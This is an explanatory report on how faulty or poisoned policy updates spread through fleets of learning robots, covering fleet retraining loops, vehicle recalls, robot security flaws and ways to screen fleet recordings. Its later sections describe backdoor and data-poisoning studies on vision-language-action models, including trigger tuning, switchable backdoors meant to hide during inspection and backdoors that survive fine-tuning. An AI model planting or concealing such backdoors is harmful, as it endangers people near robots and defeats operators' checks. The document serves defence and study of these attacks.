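# Containing faulty or malicious policy updates across fleets of learning robots

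## How a fleet shares one policy, and how a bad update reaches every robot

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction it receives, into actions. Engineers train the policy on examples or by trial and error, which produces a large file of numbers called weights. A fleet is a group of robots or vehicles that run the same or closely related software and get their updates from one operator or maker. New software or weights often arrive over the air (OTA), meaning over a network, so the machines don't have to visit a workshop.

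The robots in a learning fleet send records of what they did to a central computer, which retrains their shared policy on those records and sends the new version to every robot. A robot in one building can then benefit from what went wrong in another. But the same process can spread the effects of a single flawed recording, tampered file or training error to the whole fleet.

### The learning loop

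Two studies document this loop on real hardware. Both start from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes a method called Collective Experience Learning. This study trained a separate policy for each of five tasks and used up to 96 robots at once.

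In the 96-robot run, the task was to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Each robot films its table with three cameras and sends the images and its joint positions to a data centre. The policy runs there and returns the next 30 small movements, about one second of work. The robot carries them out, sends new images, and repeats this for two to three minutes. A human operator then marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the table. The complete recording, about 1.58 gigabytes, leaves the robot site only after that. Each robot delivers one recording roughly every four minutes.

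Successful recordings from the whole fleet go into one shared store, and training pushes the policy toward the actions in them. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds from just before the end, searches the store for successful attempts that passed through a similar moment, and trains on those stretches more often. It does not train the policy to imitate the failed actions. If one robot keeps dropping the lid, the next policy for every robot is trained more on successful lid handling. When the researchers switched off this search in a 16-robot comparison, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 64.2%.

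After every 500 training steps, each one a small adjustment of the weights, the new version replaces the old one on the servers that drive the robots. In the same 16-robot comparison, synchronising more often did not raise the success rate, which was 75.0% when synchronising every 100 steps and 80.0% when synchronising every 1,500. The researchers tested the final policies on two robots that had contributed no data, with 120 trials per task, and success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. The success rate for phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with the full 96 robots; the other tasks used fleets of 16 or 32.

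Wang and colleagues ran a tighter loop. Their central trainer broadcast the shared policy every 50 training steps, and each robot loaded the new version between attempts. A published version reached a robot in 38 seconds at the median and 55 seconds at the 99th percentile. After four hours of this, about 60 robot-hours of experience, the average score across the eight tasks was 0.95, against 0.88 for the same method before any online learning and 0.76 for a policy trained only to imitate human demonstrations. (The four long tasks, such as brewing tea, earned marks step by step, with half marks for a blemish or a retry, so 0.95 is not the share of flawless runs.)

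Neither study set out to build a release process. In the training procedure that Wang and colleagues published, the latest policy goes to every robot after a set number of steps, with no test first. They also list as a limitation that their framework does not explicitly model execution safety. This is tolerable in an experiment where people stand by to intervene, but it would be much less so in the homes, stores and factories where AGIBOT expects such fleets to operate, according to *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's own account of the work.

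The 96-robot design keeps the policy on the servers, never on the robots. A new version takes effect when the servers load it, so a robot receives no policy file that its own software could check or refuse.

### A broken robot and a worse policy

*Learning from Fleet Experience* shows that a fleet can lose little working time even when its robots fail often. In just under seven working hours, the researchers logged 30 incidents on 22 of the 96 robots, including exhausted computer memory, lost network connections and faulty sensors. The fleet lost only 8.3 of about 660 robot-hours to these incidents, or 1.3%, because the system restarted the affected robot's software and left the other robots working. That figure excludes failures of the shared servers or of the link to the data centre, on which every robot depended.

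Learning from too few robots did more damage. With eight robots contributing, phone packaging fell from the starting policy's 79.2% to 70.8%, and assembling a stool fell from 81.7% to 75.0%. Engineers call it a regression when a new version handles a task or situation worse than the version it replaces. With 120 trials per policy, drops of that size could be due to chance, but the steeper drops in the same results are hard to attribute to chance. Phone packaging fell to 50.8% with four robots, and phone charging fell from 60.0% to 40.0% with two. Collection time per robot was fixed, so smaller fleets also collected less data, and the study cannot separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of having less data. The researchers suspect that the successes were too few and too alike to cover the ways the policy failed, which could happen without a broken robot or an attacker.

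The 96-robot run produced 9,834 attempts, so losing 1.3% of robot time means roughly 130 fewer attempts. If the same fleet ran a policy with a success rate 8.3 percentage points lower for the same day, about 820 more attempts would fail, and restarting individual robots would not recover any of them.

A fault on one robot can also affect the shared policy. Suppose a robot's control program crashes while the data centre is still computing the robot's next movement. If the reply arrives after a replacement program has started, the recording would pair that movement with images from a different moment. This would raise no error, and the policy would be trained on the mismatched pair. The 96-robot system guards against this by tagging each message with the identity of the program that sent it and discarding replies meant for a program that no longer exists.

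### Pooled experience and federated learning

Both studies pool raw experience by sending full recordings to a central store, where staff can in principle replay them, correct a label or delete a bad batch. In federated learning, the recordings stay where they were made. Each robot or site trains locally and sends only its model changes to a server, which combines them into a single change using a formula called an aggregation rule.

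The main attraction of federated learning is privacy, since footage from a bedroom or a care ward can stay on the premises. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) presents it this way, but also notes that an attacker can corrupt it by forging the data on a device or by manipulating model parameters on the device or the server. Federated learning also makes inspection harder, because a person can watch a recording of a robot dropping a lid but cannot tell what the robot saw or did by reading the long list of numbers in a model change.

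### Where trouble enters

There are five places to watch: the data, the contributed model changes, the central training and build, the delivery channel, and contact between robots.

The data is the most exposed, because every robot and every operator adds to it. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn that a badly designed collection process can lead people to put quantity ahead of quality, and that a malicious collector could poison the data. Poisoning means corrupting a shared policy through the data or model changes that go into its training. Very little tampering may be needed. In the 96-robot system, a single success-or-failure label decides whether the policy is trained to imitate an attempt, so one wrong label is enough to put a failed attempt into the store as an example for the whole fleet.

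Contributed model changes are a risk wherever robots share what they have learned as weights. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which three robots learned a shared 3D map by exchanging neural networks. The attacker replaced most of the messages on one robot's outgoing links with a network trained on a falsified scene. This gave the attacker almost complete control of the resulting model, whose weights were at a distance of 0.028 from the attacker's, compared with 0.912 for a model trained without interference. The map showed objects that did not exist and missed some that did. When the researchers added a filter that excluded the malicious messages, the reconstructed map was within 2.30 centimetres of the honest one. The demonstration was much smaller than a fleet and tested a shared map rather than a policy.

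A bad update can also come from the central training and build process, even when every robot in the fleet is sound. Developers often train policies in simulators, using 3D models of objects that they obtain from elsewhere. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes an attack that tampers with the collision mesh, the shape a simulator uses to compute contact, which can differ from the shape it displays. The attacker needs no access to the victim's training system. In physical trials, robots with the resulting policies missed grasps, dropped objects and knocked them over. An attacker could also target the large pre-trained models that a policy is built on by planting a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a VLA model, which could inherit a backdoor from its language model that lets a harmless-looking phrase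 switch off safety-related behaviour.

Every update reaches the robots through the delivery channel, which comprises the servers, networks and credentials between them and the trainer. A sound policy can be altered or replaced on the way. Where the policy runs in the cloud, an intruder on the connection can send movement commands directly. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies, and found only six attacks and two defences that concerned robot middleware, networks and outside services. They caution that such counts measure research attention and are a poor guide to actual danger.

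Contact between robots is the last of the five. Robots in a warehouse or on a road exchange positions, task assignments and warnings. Liu and colleagues argue that if the fleet's planning software treats each robot as a trusted sensor, an attacker who compromises one robot can reach its peers while bypassing the central server and any checks there. In their survey, they found four attack studies and four defence studies on the subject.

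Both faults and attacks can occur at each of these places, and the physical result may not show which one happened. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that hits an obstacle. It may have misperceived the obstacle, or someone may have put up a pattern designed to make the camera miss it, and the collision is the same. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on robot security and privacy, also count both adversarial and non-adversarial causes as risks, and classify each by where it starts, not where the harm appears. The cause hardly matters in the first hour of a response, because operators have to remove the bad version from the robots either way.

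Whether an update is faulty or malicious matters for testing and repair. An attacker, unlike a fault, can adapt to the tests. Liu and colleagues note that the better backdoors are optimised to preserve performance on ordinary tasks, so a high success rate is no evidence that a policy is clean. Removing a malicious update also doesn't stop the contributor from sending another. Designers who want protection from both faults and attacks plan for a Byzantine robot, a contributor that may send anything, whether through a fault or on an attacker's orders.

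### The arithmetic of shared failure

If a thousand robots each have a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the fleet averages one failure a day. About 37% of days have no failures, and some have two or three. Five or more failures occur on about one day in 270, and ten or more almost never occur in a day. An operator can prepare for this with a technician and a few spare machines.

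If the thousand robots instead share a single fault that strikes with the same probability of 0.001 a day, the average is still one robot failure a day. But all thousand robots fail together on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The chance of at least one shared failure within a year is about 31%. Spare robots do not help if they run the same policy, because they share the fault.

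Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. For $N$ robots that each fail with probability $p$, and whose failures have a correlation of $\rho$ between any two robots, the variance of the daily number of failures is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

For the example fleet, this is about 1 when $\rho = 0$, 11 when $\rho = 0.01$, and about 999 when $\rho = 1$. So a reliability figure measured on robots one at a time, however good, is very little help in predicting how bad the fleet's worst day could be.

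A flaw in a shared policy does not always make every robot fail at once. Most flaws show only in particular situations, which the robots meet at different times, so a regression may look like a modest rise in failures across the fleet. A backdoor is more dangerous because whoever planted it may be able to trigger it in many robots at once.

Safety engineers call the general problem common cause failure, and their standard answer is to use diverse components that do the same job in different ways. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) cites the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems of the same design as the primary systems failed in the same way. It also explains that diversity often helps less than people hope. The benefit depends on how far the components' failures correlate, and independent developers tend to make similar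 mistakes because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone. An operator who splits a fleet between two policies trained on the same pooled recordings should therefore expect many of the policies' failures to coincide.

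## Failures that have spread through real fleets

Most of the public record of shared failures comes from road vehicles, because US rules require car makers to file a report on each safety defect. The dates and causes in these reports are the car makers' own account. Other robots tend to appear in the record only when a security researcher publishes a flaw.

### Faults that arrived with an update

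Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released new driving software on 20 August 2025 and had deployed it widely by mid-September. Its cars already had a feature meant to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and that feature had caused no trouble around school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could compute that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo described this cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It estimated that all 3,067 vehicles listed in the report had the fault.

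In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus had folded in its stop arm, the hinged stop sign on its side. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

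Waymo gave no exact date for its engineers' discovery, so it is unclear whether they found the problem before the regulator did. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that drove around a stopped school bus on 22 September, near students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week and says similar incidents had very likely already happened. At that rate, the cars covered some 16 million miles during the eight weeks.

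The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether the company would comply and whether it had a software fix (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo had finished installing one a week earlier. When the company announced the recall on 5 December, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

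At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus as students were boarding. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car first stopped correctly. Its software then prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises driverless cars, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November fix concerned cars that misjudged whether they were blocking a bus, so it could not have corrected a wrong answer from a person.

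Whether the fix worked is still in dispute. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents had occurred after the company reported the repair complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened in the winter, or if they never led to a citation.

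A fault can also spread from one part of a vehicle to another. On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, for its telematics box, which handles the car's communications. The update could disrupt the link between that box and the processor that controls the hybrid drive, and the processor might then reset while the car was moving and cut its power. Over the weekend, owners reported sudden power losses and tows to dealers, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. When Jeep learned of the problem, it cancelled the update and sent out another meant to restore the previous version.

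Jeep's manufacturer, FCA US, reported 24,238 vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). A Canadian notice, *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025), added 1,707. FCA US opened its formal defect investigation on 14 October, the same day NHTSA phoned to pass on more than 200 owner complaints. By then the company had 111 customer-assistance records and 69 field reports that might concern the fault, the earliest from the day of the release. It knew of no accidents or injuries.

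Tesla had reacted faster to a bad release four years earlier. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, it released beta 10.3 of its driver-assistance software to 11,728 cars in a limited early-access group. When a car woke from a low-power mode, two of its chips could lose contact with each other. The neural networks that process camera video then ran irregularly, so the software could miscalculate the speeds of nearby vehicles and brake hard for no reason.

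The next morning, customers began reporting false alarms and braking. Within hours, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it restored an earlier version, switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or did both. Switching off the braking also removed a real protection, so it could only be a stopgap. Tesla's engineers reproduced the problem that evening, and a corrected version began rolling out on Monday morning. The company received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes.

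The largest case involved Windows computers rather than robots, but its cause is unusually well documented. CrowdStrike makes security software and regularly sends its customers' computers small files of rules for detecting attacks. On 19 July 2024 it released a file with a rule that made the software read 21 items of input, although the software supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing item crashed the computer. The rules in earlier releases and tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software had never tried to read that item. CrowdStrike's checking tool wrongly treated all 21 items as available, and it approved the file.

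CrowdStrike's faulty update file was live for 78 minutes on 19 July, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that it hit about 8.5 million devices, an average of roughly 109,000 a minute, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Withdrawing the file protected the computers that had not loaded it, but many of the others were stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. On 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online.

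CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists six findings, including that the company did not test each new rule inside the program that would run it and did not release the rules in stages. CrowdStrike put each new version of its main program through an extensive certification process, but it treated rule files as configuration data and could send them out between certifications. A robot operator could easily treat policy weights the same way, because new weights change what the robot does without changing its program code.

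A small trial would have exposed some of these faults much more easily than others. Suppose each company had first sent its update to 500 machines for four days. If complaints had arrived at the same rate as across the whole fleet, Jeep could have expected about four complaints to the regulator, and Tesla one or two customer reports. CrowdStrike would have needed only a handful of computers to detect its fault. Waymo would have had about a one-in-seven chance of receiving a single citation, though its own monitoring would have improved the odds of detection because it catches events that the police miss. Even so, simulating encounters with school buses is a better way to find a fault that produces less than one citation per million miles than waiting for real encounters.

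### Faults the fleet had all along

Two of Waymo's 2026 recalls concern behaviour that the company did not trace to a particular release. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and slowed but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and a period that begins in March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for up to four years.

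Waymo therefore had no sound earlier version to return to. Instead, on the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May.

The second recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks on 11 April, and five cars did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Twelve of these 13 entries fell on two days, as one would expect from cars that share a policy, since many of them can meet the same unfamiliar situation at a single set of roadworks.

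Waymo restricted freeway driving in April until it had measures to improve how the cars responded to freeway closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the Bay Area entries in May. In June it installed software that recognises construction zones better and gives more weight to avoiding them, and it began resuming freeway service on 25 June. The software may not have fixed the problem. In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported that the cars were staying off freeways because the company had no final fix.

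Long-standing faults also escape a common release test for regressions, in which engineers run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare the results. If both versions drive into flood water, the comparison shows no difference. To catch this fault, someone has to have thought of flooded roads and decided in advance what the car must do there.

### Attacks: one criminal campaign and several demonstrations

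Criminals have used a vehicle updater to spread malware. In June 2026 the security company Kaspersky found malware on DoFun head units, the Android-based consoles that run a car's navigation and entertainment. It was installed by the console's legitimate updater, which installs whatever updates a server lists. A setting in the server's message allowed the updater to add apps that had never been on the device. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* attributes the campaign with high confidence to the MoYu Group, which has links to BADBOX, an earlier network of hijacked devices.

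The attackers wanted to commit advertising fraud and to route other people's internet traffic through the cars' connections. Kaspersky did not report any interference with driving, but the malware could download and run further code, so its operators were not limited to those uses. Three download addresses carry dates between November 2024 and June 2026, which suggests that the campaign ran for about 19 months before Kaspersky noticed it. Kaspersky did not say how many cars were infected or how the group became able to send software through the updater. DoFun said it had fixed the security problems after Kaspersky notified it.

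The cars received the malware through the same channel as their genuine updates, so an owner who left automatic updates on would have had no protection. Update signing, which lets a machine check who approved a file, could have helped if the attackers could not also obtain a valid signature.

Shark's robot vacuums had a different weakness. Each vacuum held a digital certificate that identified it to the company's cloud service. The service checked that the certificate was genuine but did not limit its use to that vacuum, so someone with one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same cloud region. A researcher known as tokay0 demonstrated this on two vacuums he had bought, using the certificate from one to gain remote control of the other, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

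An attacker might have reached far more machines. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in 24 hours of observing one region, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a probe. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that the researcher told the manufacturer, SharkNinja, on 1 March. The company fixed the flaw 141 days later, on 20 July. It made the fix entirely on its own servers, so every vacuum was protected at once and no owner had to install anything.

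A similar flaw at the drone maker DJI did let a customer into strangers' robot vacuums, though by accident. He was building an app to steer his own vacuum with a game controller when he found that his login also worked for roughly 7,000 others in more than 20 countries, according to IAPP's *Thought for the week*.

In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw that could have let an infection spread between robots made by the Chinese company Unitree without a central server. The flaw was in the Bluetooth setup of two four-legged models and two humanoids. These robots relied on secret keys built into their software, but the keys had become public, so anyone nearby who had them could take full control. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports the researchers' warning that an infected robot could search for others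 within range and infect them. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris also pointed out that an intruder could stop a robot from installing new firmware, including any fix for the flaw.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out.

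In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new way to take over Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. This time part of the flaw was in the cloud service, which would release a robot's key to any account holder without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme tested robot-to-robot spread on only two G1s in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The test shows that the infection can pass between robots, but gives little idea how fast it would move through a warehouse, where robots come and go and Bluetooth range is short. Unitree had added the missing ownership check in July. On 1 September it released firmware that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, though Laflamme had not checked the fix himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

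An infection that spreads over Bluetooth bypasses any checks on releases, so cutting the robots off from one another is the quicker defence. The security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to turn off Bluetooth and use isolated Wi-Fi networks.

Weaknesses like these are common, and many have no known fix. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of them. Of its 255 robot-specific entries, 167 described flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group could confirm fixes for only 127 of the 255, about half, compared with 90% for AI software.

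None of the attacks above altered a learned policy. The intruders, real or hypothetical, went through credentials, wireless setup and an updater, which were easier targets than the training process. The evidence for poisoned robot policies still comes from laboratory experiments, such as the work on tampered simulator objects described earlier. An operator with limited time would do well to secure the ordinary software first, although these cases don't rule out undetected poisoning.

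### The cases side by side

The last column is an inference from how each failure got through, except for CrowdStrike, which identified the missing steps itself.

| Case | Entry point | Machines reached | Time to detection | Step that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Driving software release | 3,067 | First known event 33 days after release; cause found in October | Simulated school-bus stops before release |
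| Jeep hybrids, 2025 | Over-the-air update to the telematics box | 24,238 in the US, 1,707 in Canada | First complaints the same day; formal investigation after 4 days | Trial on a few hundred cars |
| Tesla beta 10.3, 2021 | Over-the-air update | 11,728 | Next morning | Tests on cars waking from low-power mode |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Detection-rule file | About 8.5 million computers | Withdrawn after 78 minutes | Running the file on a few computers first |
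| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | No particular release identified | 3,791 | Up to 4 years; restrictions on the day of the incident | Tests on flooded fast roads |
| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | No particular release identified | 3,871 | Up to 4 years; review began 9 days after the first dated entry | Tests with closed ramps and coned-off lanes |
| DoFun head units (criminal use) | Built-in updater | Unknown | About 19 months, judging by download addresses | Refusing apps without the maker's valid approval |
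| Unitree, 2025 (demonstration) | Bluetooth setup | No known criminal spread; four models vulnerable | Unknown; researchers contacted the company in May 2025 | A separate secret key for each robot |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 (demonstration) | Bluetooth setup and cloud service | 2 in the test | Unknown; cloud gap closed in July 2026 | Checking ownership before releasing a key |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 (demonstration) | Cloud credentials | 2 in the test; about 674,000 responded to a probe | Unknown; reported 1 March, fixed 20 July | Limiting each certificate to its own machine |

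## Screening the experience that robots send back

The intruders in those cases left the training data alone, but laboratory experiments show that they would have needed to change very little of it to do harm. An operator who retrains a shared policy on the fleet's recordings therefore has to decide which ones to use. The screening has to deal with honest mistakes as well as sabotage, because most bad recordings will come from problems such as a wrong success label or a camera knocked out of line.

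### How a few recordings can plant a backdoor

A policy that learns by imitation reproduces the movements in its training recordings. An attacker can plant a backdoor by supplying recordings in which a trigger, such as a blue mug on the table or an odd word in the instruction, appears together with the wrong movements. The policy learns to associate the trigger with those movements. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports a strong effect from poisoning about 2.3% of the data.

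If an attacker poisons a fraction $\rho$ of the recordings, training minimises roughly

$$(1-\rho)\,E_{\text{ordinary}} + \rho\,E_{\text{poisoned}},$$

where each $E$ is the policy's average error on that kind of recording. With $\rho = 0.01$, the poisoned recordings carry only 1% of the weight. But the ordinary recordings never contain the trigger, so the policy can learn the planted response and get hardly any worse at ordinary work.

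*!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) showed on a real arm that a few poisoned recordings can make a policy fail when its instruction contains a trigger word. SmolVLA, a small open VLA model, was trained to put a Lego brick on a black square, using 320 clean recordings. After three poisoned recordings were added, the arm failed in all 90 attempts with the trigger word. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, the same as before. The trigger word alone lowered the unpoisoned policy's success rate to 27.8%, and a single poisoned recording lowered it further to 6.7%.

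Factory arms were just as easy to corrupt. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered five recordings, a tenth of their training set. Two commercial arms then dropped a part in 36 of 40 attempts when a certain everyday object was in view, and did the job properly in 37 of 40 attempts when it was not.

These studies poisoned recordings of people steering robot arms, whereas a learning fleet mostly records its own attempts. But the 96-robot system also trains its policy to imitate whatever someone has marked as a success, so a forged recording should work similarly there. This is an inference, since none of these studies poisoned a learning fleet.

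### What the attacks of 2026 achieved

Making a robot carry out an attacker's task is harder than making it fail. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted this by poisoning 1% of the demonstrations. They tested four VLA models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. With the trigger in view, the policies completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of attempts on average, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 3.8 percentage points. The team also trained one of the models, π0.5, for a real arm, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations per task. The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 attempts and failed at the instructed task in 72.

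A single bad contributor would probably do less damage, because Huang and colleagues controlled the training as well as the data. When they adapted two earlier attacks, which use a fixed trigger and ordinary training, to the same 1% budget, the better one averaged only 15.5%. Much of the difference came from tuning the trigger's appearance against a copy of the policy, which is a good reason to keep a fleet's weights private. In one set of simulated tasks, a tuned trigger reached 68.8% even with ordinary training, while an untuned one reached only 20.4% with the special training.

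Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, built backdoors that one phrase in the instruction turns on and another turns off, even when the physical trigger is present. An attacker could use the off switch to hide the behaviour during an inspection. With 20% of SmolVLA's training data poisoned, the two switchable versions produced the planted movement on 63% to 71% of test inputs, and on none when the instruction included the phrase that turns the backdoor off. The tests compared the policy's first predicted movement with the attacker's target on 100 recorded frames, so they are weaker evidence than robot trials. The demonstration on a physical arm was scripted and did not use a poisoned policy.

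Screening the fleet's own recordings does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the pre-trained base model. Developers usually fine-tune such a model by continuing its training on their own examples. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, placed a backdoor in the parts of a base model that fine-tuning barely changes. After fine-tuning on clean data, the trigger still eliminated about 95% of OpenVLA-7B's normal success rate on LIBERO, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack. On a real arm the figure was 79.8%, but the unpoisoned policy succeeded in only 29.3% of attempts there, so there were few successes to eliminate.

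| Study | Model and test | Share of data poisoned | Success of the planted behaviour | Loss on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Four VLA models, LIBERO | 1% | 78.2% | 3.8 points |
| Huang and colleagues | π0.5, real arm | About 1% | 57.5% | 2.5 points |
| Syeda and Elmahallawy | SmolVLA, recorded frames | 20% | 63–71% | Little or none; 83–91% of test episodes completed |
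| Zhou and colleagues | OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO | Attacker controlled the base model | 95.3% | 1.4 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | Attacker controlled the base model | 79.8% | 1.0 point |
| Bühler and Schutera | SmolVLA, real arm | 0.9% | 100% (task failure) | None visible |
| Zhang and colleagues | Imitation policy, two industrial arms | 10% | 90% | Unknown; 37 of 40 attempts succeeded |

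Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a planted behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained a poisoned policy for 5,000 more steps on clean demonstrations, and the success rate of the attacker's task fell from 86.4% to 73.4%. Zhang and colleagues tried the same approach on an industrial arm, and the planted behaviour still appeared in three or four of every five trials. It is therefore much better to stop a poisoned recording before training.

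### Tying each recording to a known robot

Each robot can hold a secret key in a tamper-resistant chip and use it to sign its recordings. The server then rejects any recording that comes from an unknown sender or was altered in transit. Signatures also stop one attacker from posing as many robots. The server must check that each key is used to sign only its own robot's recordings, the kind of check that Shark's cloud service lacked. But a valid signature proves only that the key was used. An intruder who has taken over a robot can make it sign forgeries, and a person can steer a sound robot through a bad demonstration.

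Remote attestation makes a takeover easier to notice. As the robot starts up, the chip takes a fingerprint of each program before the program runs, then signs the list of fingerprints. The server compares this list with the approved versions. If someone has replaced the recording software, the operator can refuse the robot's data. This check covers only startup, so it can miss an intruder who later exploits a flaw in an approved program. It also gives no information about what is in front of the cameras.

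Each recording also needs a history. A useful one lists the robot, its software and policy versions, the camera calibration, the time, and the people who steered the robot and judged the result. This catches nothing by itself, but when staff find one bad recording, they can use the history to find everything else from the same source. (Removing its influence from a policy that has already learned from it is a harder job, and belongs to the repair of a bad release.)

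Bühler and Schutera want open robotics projects to make the origin of data a priority. They estimate that poisoning 1% of one community collection of 22,900 recordings would take about 230 recordings, which an attacker could make from existing footage without owning a robot. Honest data can also contain errors. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) assembled 52,598 recordings to train a model that judges robot attempts. A small number did not match the loading software's count, and Chen could not find out why.

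### Checking whether the attempt succeeded

A vision-language model can check a success label against the instruction and images of the attempt. This should catch careless labels and some sabotage. In the poisoned demonstrations that Huang and colleagues used, the instruction asks for one object and the arm moves another, so a competent model would mark the attempt as a failure. It would miss an attempt that completes the task after a dangerous detour.

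The judges' accuracy depends heavily on the setting. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%. The model that Chen trained scored 95.2% on new attempts by a familiar type of robot, but 78.2% on attempts from laboratories and robots outside its robot training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which saw fewer images, scored 93.3% on the familiar type of robot.

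*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 somewhat older judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, and the best scored 77%. Judges did well when they could see which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts touch. When the images were ambiguous, the judges tended to call the attempt a success. This is the more harmful mistake for a fleet, because the policy then learns from a failure as if it were a success. For assembly tasks, a force sensor or an electrical test of the finished part would be better evidence than video.

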